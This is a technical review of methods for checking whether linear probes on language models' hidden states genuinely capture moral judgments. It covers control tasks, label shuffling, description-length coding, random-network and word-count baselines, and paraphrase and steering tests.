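Even a perfect result on this control would not rule out a probe that relies on cues other than verbs, such as the length of the text or the presence of an apology. The random verdicts depend on verbs, so the task measures only memory for verbs. The control also would not detect a probe that combines facts. Subtracting excuse from harm, as in the smashed window example, predicts the human verdicts but not the random ones, so a probe that did this could be highly selective even if the model had never combined the two.

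High selectivity indicates that the representation contains something systematically related to the labels. For moral labels, a probe could achieve it by applying a rule learned from the annotators to representations of harm and excuse. Barez and colleagues therefore claim too much for moral probes when they write that high selectivity indicates that a probe succeeds because the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

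### Holding a known cue fixed

A researcher needs to know both whether a probe could memorise verbs and how much doing so would help it predict the human verdicts. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) faced the same problem with a different cue in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, and used a separate control for each question.

They studied language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They took the hidden state at each token of the reasoning and inserted it into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. If the model answered correctly, they labelled the hidden state "recovering", and otherwise "failed". They trained a linear probe to predict this label from the hidden state and scored it by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen recovering state above a randomly chosen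 failed one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

Position was the obvious confound, since states from early in the reasoning recovered the answer more often than later ones. A probe could do fairly well by detecting a state's position and predicting the usual recovery rate for that position.

Mehrafarin and Konstas tested whether probes could detect position by giving all states at the same position one random label, while keeping the overall share of successes the same. This is the same idea as giving each word a random tag. They also tested how much position would help with the real labels by shuffling those labels among the states at each position. Each position kept its exact success rate, but the successes were assigned to questions at random, so a probe trained on these labels can learn only the success rates.

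| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

These are averages over 25 reasoning tasks. The probes could detect position to some extent, but this added little to their scores. For Llama, the success rates alone raised the score 0.05 above chance, while the real probe scored 0.34 above chance. The probes beat the within-position control on all 25 tasks for both models, though in one case only just. On questions about cause and effect, Qwen's probe scored 0.52, barely better than guessing.

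To make the comparison fair, Mehrafarin and Konstas also gave each control probe the same penalty on large weights as its paired real probe, and tested every probe on questions it had not been trained on.

The equivalent of the within-position control for moral probes is to shuffle human verdicts among scenarios with the same verb. If annotators labeled 18 of the 20 "stole" scenarios wrong, 18 still have that label after the shuffle, but which 18 is random. Suppose that for half of the 200 verbs, 90% of the scenarios have the same verdict, and for the other half 60% do. Guessing each verb's usual verdict would be right 75% of the time.

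Suppose, again with invented figures, that the linear probe scores 68% on these shuffled verdicts and the network 74%. On the real verdicts, the network scored 86%, 11 points more than it could score from perfect knowledge of the verbs alone. Its selectivity of 5 suggested that it was memorising, and it probably does use the verbs, but it must also use something else. The two controls test different things, and a researcher who ran only the first might have discarded a useful probe.

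The same method works for any cue that researchers can name in advance. They could shuffle labels among scenarios of similar length, or separately within the short ETHICS items and the long Reddit posts. The method is harder to use with several cues at once, because if the scenarios in a group must share a verb, a length and a topic, many groups will contain only one scenario, and shuffling a single label changes nothing.

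Another option is to remove the cue when writing the scenarios. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses pairs of texts that contain the same morally loaded verb and differ only in context. A probe that has learned only the verb's usual verdict does no better than chance, because it is right on one text in each pair and wrong on the other.

### Does control accuracy measure only the probe?

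Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as tasks that only the probe itself can learn. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a result that is hard to reconcile with this description. They turned each tagging question into a prompt and had GPT-2 produce the tag, instead of attaching a classifier to its hidden states. They kept GPT-2's weights fixed and trained only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens, placed before the question to steer the model towards the task.

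They tested this method and two ordinary probes with real tags, with one random tag per word, and on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. They reasoned that a good method should do badly on the random network, which has learned nothing about language.

| Method | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real tags, random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 | 13.14% |
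| Probe with a hidden layer | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 | 47.89% |
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 | 38.84% |

Prompting is the worst of the three methods on selectivity but the best on the random-network test, since always guessing the most common tag would score 12.58%. Both tests are meant to show how much a method learns on its own, but they give opposite rankings.

Li and colleagues blame the assumption behind control tasks, which is that random tags are unrelated to the representation, so accuracy on them reflects only the probe's ability to learn. If that were so, a probe should learn the tags equally well from any hidden states. But when they repeated the control task on the random network, accuracy fell from 74.48% to 7.66% for prompting, from 69.58% to 45.71% for the probe with a hidden layer, and from 48.75% to 35.76% for the linear probe. Control accuracy therefore depends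 on the hidden states as well as the probe.

The finding seems right, and Hewitt and Liang's comparison of ELMo's two layers already pointed towards it. To learn a random tag for "dog", a probe has to recognise "dog", and some hidden states make this easier than others. It is less clear that prompting is more trustworthy. Its prefix works through the whole network, and Li and colleagues suggest that the noise in a random network may prevent the prefix from learning anything. If so, the 13.14% shows that prompting needs a working model, but not how much the prefix would learn by itself when it has one. Li and colleagues also say that their method still involves training and could learn part of the task from the labels.

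The objection limits what a moral control task can show. If accuracy on verdicts randomly assigned to each verb fell from 70% at layer 20 to 55% at layer 60, while accuracy on the human verdicts stayed the same, selectivity would rise by 15 points. The rise might only mean that the verb is harder to recover from the last token's hidden state at layer 60. Comparing two probes on the same hidden states avoids this problem, because the verb is equally available to both.

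Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction between extracting information and learning a task, so they would not be surprised that the two tests conflict. But a researcher can accept their argument and still want to know how much a probe had to learn to reach its accuracy.

### Counting the cost of learning the labels

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure that cost directly. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states x₁ to xₙ, but only Alice has the labels y₁ to yₙ. She wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already had a trained probe that assigns probabilities to labels, she would need

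−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

bits. A label that the probe considers likely is cheap to send, and a surprising one is expensive. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so Alice must also give him, in some form, whatever the probe learned. The total is the description length. It is short only if a probe predicts the labels well and is also easy to specify.

One version, the online code, avoids sending the probe. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels without any compression, which costs log₂ K bits each when there are K possible labels. She and Bob both train the same probe on that block. She uses it to compress the next block, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on until block S:

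L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(next block of labels | their hidden states), summing over i from 1 to S − 1

Here θᵢ denotes the probe's weights after training on the first i blocks. A probe that learns quickly needs few bits to encode the later blocks.

A dataset might contain 1,000 moral scenarios, each with two possible verdicts, split into blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. Sending all the verdicts uncompressed takes 1,000 bits. If the first block is sent uncompressed and the probe needs 0.7 bits per verdict in the second, 0.5 in the third and 0.4 in the last, the total is 100 + 70 + 100 + 240 = 510 bits. A probe that learns more slowly might need 0.95, 0.8 and 0.5 bits per verdict in those three blocks, for a total of 655 bits. Both probes might reach the same accuracy when trained on all 1,000 scenarios.

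Voita and Titov's other version, the variational code, charges for the weights explicitly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Alice and Bob agree on a distribution α over possible weights before training, and training produces a distribution β. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far β has moved from α, and so how much they must communicate about the probe. The second is the average code length of the labels when the weights θ are drawn from β.

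To test the method, they repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with a larger probe that has two hidden layers. The online code lengths are in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (words without context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

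At layer 0, accuracy is higher for the random tags than for the real ones, presumably because a word alone determines its random tag, while its real tag can depend on the sentence. But the random tags take about 1.7 times as many bits, and the probe gets them right only after learning a long list of separate facts.

The variational code gave similar results and also showed how large a probe each task needed, because its training method removes units the probe doesn't need. At layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers started with 1,000 units each. After training, 55 and 35 units remained for real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for random tags. Hewitt and Liang had to search for a small probe by hand, but this method determines the size during training.

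Description length also depended less than accuracy did on arbitrary choices in the probe's design. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on layer 0. The random tags had higher accuracy in eight of them, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten.

For moral probes, the online code would quantify the earlier point that success with few labels counts against memorisation. It would also work on datasets where every scenario occurs once, because researchers can compare the code length with the length of the uncompressed labels without needing a control task.

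A short code shows that the labels follow a strong and simple pattern in the hidden states, but that pattern may still come from the scenarios' wording. Suppose the presence or absence of a single word gave the right verdict in 90% of the 1,000 scenarios. Alice could name the word from a vocabulary of 50,000 in about 16 bits and then send the verdicts in 0.47 bits each. The total would be 485 bits, fewer than the fast-learning probe's 510. The rule that subtracts excuse from harm would also have a short code.

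## How well do probes do on untrained models and on the words alone?

Shuffling verdicts among scenarios with the same verb shows how much of a probe's accuracy the verbs could explain, but researchers must first choose which cue to test. Two other baselines do not require this choice. Researchers can train the same probe on an untrained network, which has the same design as the model but random weights, or train a classifier on the words of the scenarios alone. If either scores about as high as the original probe, the probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the model learned anything about morality.

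### Why random weights are enough to pass

An untrained network has learned nothing about language, but its hidden states still depend on the text. A language model first looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Before training, these numbers are random, but "stole" has the same ones every time it occurs, and "watered" has different ones. A probe can therefore learn to associate the numbers for "stole" with the label "wrong".

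The simplest case is a linear probe on the average of a scenario's embeddings. If e₁ to eₙ are the embeddings of its n words, the probe computes

w·(e₁ + … + eₙ)/n + b = (w·e₁ + … + w·eₙ)/n + b

Each word adds a fixed amount, w·eᵢ, whatever the other words are, so the probe is a word-count classifier with a score for each word. If the embeddings have 2,048 dimensions and the scenarios contain no more than 2,048 different words, a probe on random embeddings can give every word any score. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* and *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* both train moral probes on averages over all the tokens of a text, but they average activations from the model's layers, where the tokens have already influenced each other.

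Layers with random weights blur this information but don't erase it. In most language models, each layer adds its output to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so a trace of the embedding survives. This is how Li and colleagues' linear probe could do much better than guessing on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

Zhang and Bowman (2018) found this baseline surprisingly strong in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They trained LSTMs, a type of network that was common before the current design of language models, on tasks such as predicting the next word or translating English into German. They left one LSTM with random weights. Their probes had a hidden layer of 1,000 units and predicted each word's part of speech and a finer grammatical tag, from a set of 1,327, that records how the word combines with its neighbours. When the probes were trained on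 all the labelled sentences, the random network was only 3 points behind the best trained one on parts of speech and 8 points behind on the finer tags.

Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was recognising a word's neighbours in the hidden state and memorising which tags went with which combinations of words. To check, they trained classifiers to identify a neighbouring word from a hidden state, and these did better on the random network than on any trained one. When they retrained the tagging probes on 1% of the labelled sentences, the best trained network lost 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on the finer tags. The random network fell below all the trained ones, and even below a rule that ignores context and gives each word its most common tag.

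A moral probe may need the same check. For the commonsense part of ETHICS, 1% of the training items would be about 140. Probes on a trained model and an untrained one might score about the same with all the labels, while the trained model's probe scores much higher with only 140. That would mean a probe can learn the labels from either model given enough examples, but training the language model made them much easier to learn.

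### Equal accuracy, different selectivity

Hewitt and Liang also included an untrained network when they compared ELMo's two layers on real and random tags. Their untrained network used ELMo's trained word embeddings, and only the part that combines words in context had random weights. These are the results for the linear probe:

| Hidden states | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
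| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The probe on ELMo's second layer was 96.6% accurate on the real tags, only 0.3 points better than the probe on the untrained network. But it was ten points worse at the random tags, so its selectivity was higher. Hewitt and Liang infer that it could rely less on word identity, and so must have reached 96.6% by using something that ELMo learned in training. A researcher who compared only accuracy on the real tags might conclude that the second layer adds nothing about parts of speech.

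The inference is plausible, but "must" is a little strong, since the probe still recalled the random tag for 65% of words and could have used word identity to predict many of the real tags. The accuracies were nearly tied because most words usually take the same tag, so knowing the word already gives a very high score and leaves little room for anything else to help. Accuracy alone did separate the untrained network from ELMo on the harder task of finding which word each word depends on, where the simpler of Hewitt and Liang's two probes scored 79.9% on the untrained network and 89.7% and 84.5% on ELMo's two layers.

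If a probe does equally well on a trained and an untrained network, the result is hard to interpret when the words alone predict most of the labels. They could easily do so in moral scenarios where one word, such as "stole", nearly determines the label.

### A test with many random networks

A single untrained network may do unusually well or badly by luck, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a significance test that uses many untrained networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that appeared to respond.

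For a probe, the test has three steps:

1. Train the probe on the real model and record its test accuracy.
2. Draw new random weights for the model B times, and train and test a new probe each time.
3. Compute p = (1 + the number of random models that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

Suppose a moral probe scores 84% on the trained model, and 2 of 20 random models score 84% or more. Then p = 3/21, or about 0.14, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. If no random model reaches 84%, p = 1/21, or about 0.048. This is the smallest p-value possible with 20 random models. With 100, the smallest is about 0.0099.

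The added 1 counts the trained model itself. If training made no difference, each of the 21 models would be equally likely to come first, so the trained model would come first by chance one time in 21.

The paper applies the test to three probes, with 100 random models for each. One probe uses BERT's hidden states to predict whether each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews is positive or negative. At every layer, the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than the random models. The significance threshold was 0.05, which means that at each layer at least five of the 100 random models did as well as the trained one.

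BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over the random models tended to grow in the later layers, and 1,000 sentences may have been too few to establish it. But a researcher who had compared the probe only with guessing would have reported that every layer represents sentiment, and the same could happen with moral labels.

In the second experiment, probes on BERT predicted parts of speech in 500 sentences, and only the middle layers passed. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information. Much of it is already in the word embeddings and remains after random layers process them, so probes on a random model also score well.

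The third experiment used Pythia-160M, a small open model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The trained embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them, gave an R² (the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe explains) of about 0.45. Random layers on top of those embeddings lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations. That difference is certainly not due to chance, but the random models varied so little that a modest improvement could produce it. A low p-value for a moral probe would likewise show that training made a difference, but not that the difference was large.

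### Randomising everything or keeping the embeddings

The BERT experiments gave the whole model new random weights, while the one with place names kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. Beating these two baselines means different things:

| Baseline | What its hidden states can still carry | What a higher score on the real model shows |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | which words occur, and some of their order | training helped, through word meanings, context or both |
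| Trained embeddings, random layers | the same, plus what the model learned about each word by itself | the trained layers' processing helped |

Trained embeddings contain a lot of information. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, built detectors for 175 categories of words, such as animals, emotions and professions, from the embeddings of four language models. They used only the sign of each number in an embedding and did not run the models. In each model, the detectors ranked a word from the category above a word from outside it more than 99% of the time on average. They tested each detector on the same words that defined its category, which inflates this figure, but every category they could test did better than random sets of 50 words.

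Trained embeddings probably group words for wrongdoing together. If "stole" and "robbed" have similar embeddings, a probe that has learned to label "stole" as wrong will tend to label "robbed" the same way, even if "robbed" never appeared in its training scenarios. Random embeddings don't place related words together, so a moral probe could do better on the trained model than on a fully random one just because the trained model has learned which words have similar meanings.

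Keeping the embeddings makes the test harder and more relevant to moral judgment, because a model has to combine the parts of a sentence to produce a verdict. Hewitt and Liang kept the embeddings in their comparison, which may be another reason their untrained network did so well.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists random rotations of the hidden states as a possible baseline. This would be useless for a linear probe. If Q is the rotation, a probe with weights Qw gives the rotated state Qh the same score that a probe with weights w gives the original state h, because (Qw)·(Qh) = w·h. The penalty on large weights does not change either. Random rotations are a better check on methods that analyze individual numbers in the hidden state, as Nalagatla and colleagues do.

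### Classifiers that only count words

A text-only baseline is a classifier trained on counts of the words in each scenario, without any input from the language model. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* uses this baseline to check moral probes on OLMo-2 1B. The baseline classifier uses TF-IDF, which gives rare words more weight than common ones. The model's developers published copies saved at many points during training, and the study examined 37 from the first 36,000 steps, as well as the finished model.

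The study compared four sets of paired sentences. In one, the two sentences differ in a single morally loaded word, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". In another, the compositional set, the verb stays the same and only one or two milder words change. The other two sets are about sentiment and grammar.

| Difference between the two versions | Word counts | Probe at step 36,000 | Probe first reaches 70% |
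|---|---|---|---|
| One morally loaded word | 86% | 96% | step 1,000 |
| One positive or negative adjective | 80% | 98% | step 2,000 |
| Mild words that change the moral meaning | 63% | 77% | step 5,000 |
| Correct or incorrect grammar | 59% | 77% | step 6,000 |

The probe figures are averages over the model's 16 layers. The probe for morally loaded words scores 46 points above guessing, but word counts alone score 36 points above guessing. On datasets whose words reveal more about the labels, probes score higher and reach 70% accuracy earlier in training. A moral probe's accuracy depends heavily on how much the words in its dataset reveal the labels, so 95% on a part of ETHICS would mean something different if word counts scored 90% on the same items than if they scored 60%.

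The compositional set has 200 pairs in four groups of 50. In one pair, a woman lies to her parents either to protect her younger brother or to humiliate him. Other pairs describe a man giving his last loaf to a hungry or a wealthy stranger, a man keeping a secret that leaves his sister safe or hurt, and a judge accepting a gift to free an innocent or a guilty prisoner. A classifier using only word counts scored between 57% and 64% on the four groups.

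To measure this baseline, the study kept the two versions of each pair together, in either the training set or the test set. If they were split, the classifier would already have seen almost the same sentence with the opposite label. This would push it towards the wrong answer and make the words look less informative than they are.

It also requires the probe to beat word counts by at least 10 percentage points on the compositional pairs. That margin seems sensible, because the test set has 80 sentences and a probe's score at one layer could easily vary by about 5 points by chance. When the probe's average score first passed 70%, at step 5,000, it was only 8 points above word counts. By step 36,000 it was 14 points above. At the best layer of the finished model, the probe scored 86%, which was 23 points above word counts.

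The study relies more on another comparison. It trained the probe on three of the four groups and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost none of the changed words with the other three. On the finished model, the probe averaged 85%, ranging from 80% to 91% across the groups, while word counts scored 60%. The study concludes that OLMo derives moral meaning from context.

This is good evidence that the probe has not just memorised a word list, but word counts are a weak baseline here. A word-count classifier treats "protect" and "safe" as unrelated, so it can transfer almost nothing it learned from one group to another. A probe on the model could use the fact that "humiliate" and "hurt" are both unpleasant words, without using the rest of the sentence. A baseline with OLMo's trained embeddings and random layers would be a stronger test of the study's conclusion.

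Two results suggest that unpleasant words don't fully explain the probe's scores. The probe scored at least 80% on the group with the hungry stranger, even though "hungry" is no more pleasant than "wealthy". It also did best in the middle layers, although the meanings of single words are available from the embeddings onwards.

### A moral probe on an untrained model

The first of the 37 copies was saved before training, so it serves as a random-model baseline for a moral probe. Training made the labels in both tests easier to predict. On the pairs with morally loaded words, the probe averaged 59% across the layers of the untrained copy, compared with 94% after 4,000 steps. In the test across compositional groups, it scored 55% on the untrained copy, 67% at step 2,000, 78% at step 5,000 and about 82% from step 9,000 onwards.

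Word counts reached 86% on the pairs with loaded words, much better than the untrained network, even though the network's hidden states depend on the same words. One likely reason is that a few hundred sentences are too few for a probe to learn a separate random code for each word, especially after several random layers have mixed the codes. Zhang and Bowman's random network failed in a similar way when they cut the labels to 1%. A moral probe can score 35 points above an untrained model but within 10 points of word counts, so a paper that reports only the untrained baseline can make the probe look better than it is.

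The comparison also used only one untrained copy of OLMo-2. With one random model (B = 1), the test from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cannot give a p-value below 0.5. This hardly matters for a gap of 35 points, but testing a gap of 3 points would require many more random models.

The untrained copy also shows that choosing the best layer afterwards can produce scores that look like a modest finding. The study trained separate probes for six areas of morality, such as care, fairness and loyalty, and tested each on 16 sentences. At the best of the 16 layers, the probes on the untrained copy scored between 62.5% and 75%, including 75% on fairness. As with shuffled labels, researchers who report the score at their model's best layer should compare it with the score at each random model's best layer.

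The study also tested whether training a model on moral text makes a moral probe more accurate. It further trained the copy from step 1,000 on one of three collections: fables and fairy tales, repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or writings by Darwin. The probe's best layer then scored 74% with the fables and fairy tales, 75% with the moral statements and 75% with Darwin, so the moral statements improved accuracy no more than Darwin's writings did.

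The three versions did differ in how much random noise the study had to add to their hidden states to bring the probe's accuracy below 60%. The model trained on repeated moral statements needed the least, partly because its hidden states contained smaller numbers, so the same noise was relatively larger. After correcting for this, its difference from the model trained on fables was only just distinguishable from zero.

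### What the trained model adds

If a moral probe beats word counts, fully random models and otherwise random models with trained embeddings, all by wide margins, then training has made the verdicts easier to predict, and some of the improvement comes from how the model combines words. But a probe that subtracts excuse from harm, as in the smashed window example, could also pass these tests, because an untrained model represents neither harm nor excuse in a form that a probe can easily use.

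The model might also make moral judgments using a more general kind of evaluation. Liga and colleagues studied this in 14 models, using pairs of short phrases in which one is better than the other. Some pairs differ morally, and others differ in prudence, manners, taste or quality of evidence. In each model, they found ten attention heads (components that bring in information from earlier tokens) that strongly affect its moral answers. When the prompt contained the word "morally", these heads accounted for the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on the other pairs (a ratio of 1.00, plus or minus about 0.08). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90.

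The same heads were about as important for phrases in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is being judged. A probe trained on moral labels could therefore be detecting a general distinction between good and bad, which an untrained network would not have learned.

The models do distinguish between the standards, however. When Liga and colleagues asked which standard a pair involved, the models favoured the annotators' answer for 81 to 92% of the prompts. A moral probe could use this information too, and its advantage over a probe on an untrained network would not show whether it did. One test would be to train a probe on moral labels and try it on rude remarks and risky shortcuts. If it separated good from bad as well there as on moral examples, it would be tracking something broader than moral wrongness.

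## Do moral probes follow moral content or the wording of the benchmark?

A classifier that counts words shows how well a benchmark's wording predicts its labels, but not whether a particular probe relies on that wording. Researchers can test this by changing the text. A probe that follows moral content should give the same prediction when they reword a scenario without changing its events, and a different prediction when they change the moral content and almost nothing else.

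### What each change to the text can rule out

A minimal pair is two texts that differ as little as possible but have opposite labels. For example, "I told my boss the report was finished, which was true" describes nothing wrong, but replacing "true" with "false" turns it into a lie. The two sentences have the same length, topic and structure, so a probe can't use these to tell them apart. But if "false" marks the wrong act in every pair, the probe can still separate them by detecting that word.

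A paraphrase removes this cue. "I let my boss think I had completed the report when I had barely started" still describes a lie without using the word "false". But paraphrasing the scenario doesn't change the question that follows it or the way the prompt lists the possible answers. To rule out those cues, researchers need to train the probe on one prompt format and test it on another (a held-out template). They might ask "Is this morally acceptable?" in training and "Did the narrator do something wrong?" in testing.

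| Test | Cue it blocks | Cue it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal pairs | length, topic, sentence structure | the words that differ within each pair |
| Paraphrases | particular words and phrases | the question and the answer options |
| Held-out templates | the format of the task | the words of the scenario |
| A new dataset | habits of the original writers | words that most writers use for wrongdoing |

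A probe that subtracts excuse from harm could still pass all of these.

### Uneven transfer between the parts of ETHICS

Xu and colleagues trained their probes on six models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters. They gave each part of ETHICS its own question:

| Part | Question in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Is this morally acceptable? |
| Deontology | Should this scenario occur? |
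| Justice | Is this scenario just? |
| Virtue | Does this behavior reflect this trait? |
| Utilitarianism | Which is preferable? |

Every prompt ended with a choice between answers A and B, and each probe took the last token's hidden state as input. Each probe was therefore trained on only one kind of question.

On Llama-3.3-70B, the probes scored highest on virtue (95%) and lowest on utilitarianism (84%). Xu and colleagues suggest that the model encodes character traits more readily than consequences, but the mix of labels may be a simpler explanation. In a sample of the virtue part that Huang and colleagues drew, 88.3% of the items had the same label, so a classifier that always gave that label would score 88.3%. If the test items of Xu and colleagues had a similar mix, their virtue probe was less than 7 points better than a constant answer. They weighted the two labels equally in training,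 but this doesn't change how a constant answer scores on the test set. For utilitarianism, they randomly placed the more pleasant situation first or second, so a constant answer scores about 50%, and the probe beat it by 34 points.

The Llama-3.3-70B probes transferred unevenly between parts of the benchmark. At a layer 65% of the way through the model, they scored 67% from deontology to virtue, for example, but 51% from commonsense to justice. Xu and colleagues had set uneven transfer as one of their conditions in advance. They reasoned that a probe relying on generic surface cues would transfer about equally well to every part, so uneven transfer counts against surface cues.

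The argument works against a cue that all five parts share, such as text length, but not against cues specific to one part. The parts differ in their questions, the kinds of items they contain and the instructions given to their writers. A probe that had learned the wording of one part would also transfer unevenly, failing on parts with different wording and doing better where the wording overlaps.

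Word cues can make probes transfer better in one direction than the other. Suppose one cue predicts the label in half of the deontology items and a second cue predicts it in the other half, while virtue items contain only the first cue, which predicts every label. A probe trained on deontology learns both cues and scores 100% on virtue. A probe trained on virtue learns only the first cue, so it guesses on half of the deontology items and scores 75%.

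Transfer also differed between models. In Mistral-7B, probes trained on the other parts scored close to chance on virtue. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, the commonsense probe failed on every other part. The two sizes of Qwen-2.5 had nearly identical patterns. All six models received the same text, so the wording alone can't explain these differences. But models may represent the same word cues differently, so the differences aren't evidence that the probes follow moral content either.

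Another of the conditions was that disagreement between probes should predict inconsistent answers. Xu and colleagues gave each scenario a conflict score:

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u), where c = 2|p − 0.5|

Here p_d and p_u are the probabilities from the deontology and utilitarianism probes, and c is a probe's confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, and a conflict score of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The models answered scenarios with high and low scores ten times each. Their answers varied more when the conflict score was high, with correlations of 0.36 for Mistral-7B, 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.29 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

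They warn that difficult scenarios may cause both the disagreement and the inconsistent answers. The prompt format is also a problem, because each scenario comes with one part's question, so at least one of the two probes is applied to a format absent from its training data. The utilitarianism probe was trained to predict which of two situations is more pleasant, and it is unclear what its output means for a question about an excuse.

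### Rewording the scenarios and steering the model

After submitting their paper, Xu and colleagues reworded test scenarios without changing the meaning and compared each probe's predictions on the two versions. The predictions correlated poorly. Xu and colleagues conclude that the probes rely partly on wording specific to ETHICS, and say that this qualifies all their claims about ethical representations.

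They call the correlation low without giving a figure, but an example shows how much accuracy a probe could lose. Suppose a probe is 95% accurate on the original scenarios, predicts each label half of the time on both versions, and its predictions on the two versions have a correlation of 0.3. The predictions then agree on (1 + 0.3)/2 = 65% of the scenarios. On the reworded versions, the probe can be right at most on those 65% and on the 5% where its original prediction was wrong, so its accuracy is 70% or less. This assumes that the rewording didn't change the correct verdicts, which researchers could check by asking people to label the new versions.

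Xu and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the hidden state while the model runs:

h′ = h + αw

The number α sets the steering strength. Steering changed how often the model preferred answer A to answer B, but it did not make its ethical answers more accurate. The researchers infer that the probe's direction has no causal link to moral reasoning, and that the probes capture the structure of the task.

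The accuracy result is weaker evidence than it seems, because adding a fixed direction to every scenario shifts the model's answers towards one verdict without helping it tell the cases apart. Suppose the direction did represent "wrong". Adding it would make the model call more acts wrong, including harmless ones. If the model had been right about 80% of wrong acts and 80% of harmless ones, it might now be right about 95% and 65%, and its accuracy on a balanced test would still be 80%.

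The shift between A and B is also ambiguous. In the utilitarianism part, the label records whether the more pleasant situation is in position A, so the probe learns to predict a position. Steering along its direction could well change the preference for A or B regardless of what the model computes about pleasure. For the other parts, researchers could swap the meanings of A and B in half of the prompts. If steering still pushed the model towards A, the direction would represent the letter. If it pushed the model towards whichever letter meant "wrong", the direction would represent the verdict. Of the two checks, the paraphrase test casts more doubt on the probes.

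When researchers know which feature of the format might help a probe, they can build it into a baseline. Huang and colleagues did this for probes that predict how far a step of written moral reasoning draws on each of five ethical theories. Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, supplied the labels by dividing 100 points among the theories. Because each of the four steps had its own instruction, the step's number already gave some information about the mixture. The baseline therefore predicted the average mixture for each step. They measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the labelled mixture y and the predicted one ŷ:

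D = Σ yₖ log(yₖ / ŷₖ), summing over the five theories

| Model | Baseline using the step number | Probe at its best layer | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.159 | 0.123 | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.165 | 0.137 | 16.8% |

The probes did learn something beyond the step number, but the improvement is modest.

### Why perfect accuracy says little

Accuracy also can't distinguish between probes when they all reach the top score. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* deals with this by comparing the directions the probes learn. It draws on Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into foundations. For each of six foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty), the study trained a probe on OLMo-2 1B to separate moral sentences from neutral ones.

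Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated 40 sentence pairs per foundation from handwritten examples. Each pair contained a moral sentence and a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs and tested on the other 8. Every probe classified all 16 test sentences correctly at its best layer.

With so few test sentences, a perfect score is weak evidence. A probe that is right 79% of the time would classify all 16 correctly in about 2% of tests, which is why the study's confidence interval for a perfect score extends down to 79%. Choosing the best of 16 layers makes a perfect score more likely.

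A larger test set would not remove the main difficulty, which is that a probe can evidently find almost any simple contrast in a language model's hidden states. The study trained six more probes in the same way on concepts unrelated to morality: sentiment, register (how formal a text is), grammaticality, tense, number and topic. With 32 training pairs each, all six also reached 100% accuracy. A perfect score for care therefore shows only that the model represents care at least as accessibly as tense.

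### What the matched comparison adds

To compare two probes, the study measured the angle between their weight lists w₁ and w₂ by the cosine:

cos(w₁, w₂) = (w₁·w₂) / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖)

The cosine between two probes is 1 if they use the same direction and 0 if their directions are perpendicular. At layer 7, it averaged 0.26 over all pairs of moral probes and 0.013 over all pairs of non-moral probes. Although the study trained each moral probe separately, they had partly learned the same thing, unlike the non-moral probes.

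The moral probes' average cosine of 0.26 would be hard to interpret without the non-moral probes, because the choice of neutral sentences can make directions look alike. When the study contrasted all six non-moral concepts with one shared set of 40 neutral sentences, instead of giving each sentence its own neutral partner, their average cosine rose to 0.53, about twice the moral figure.

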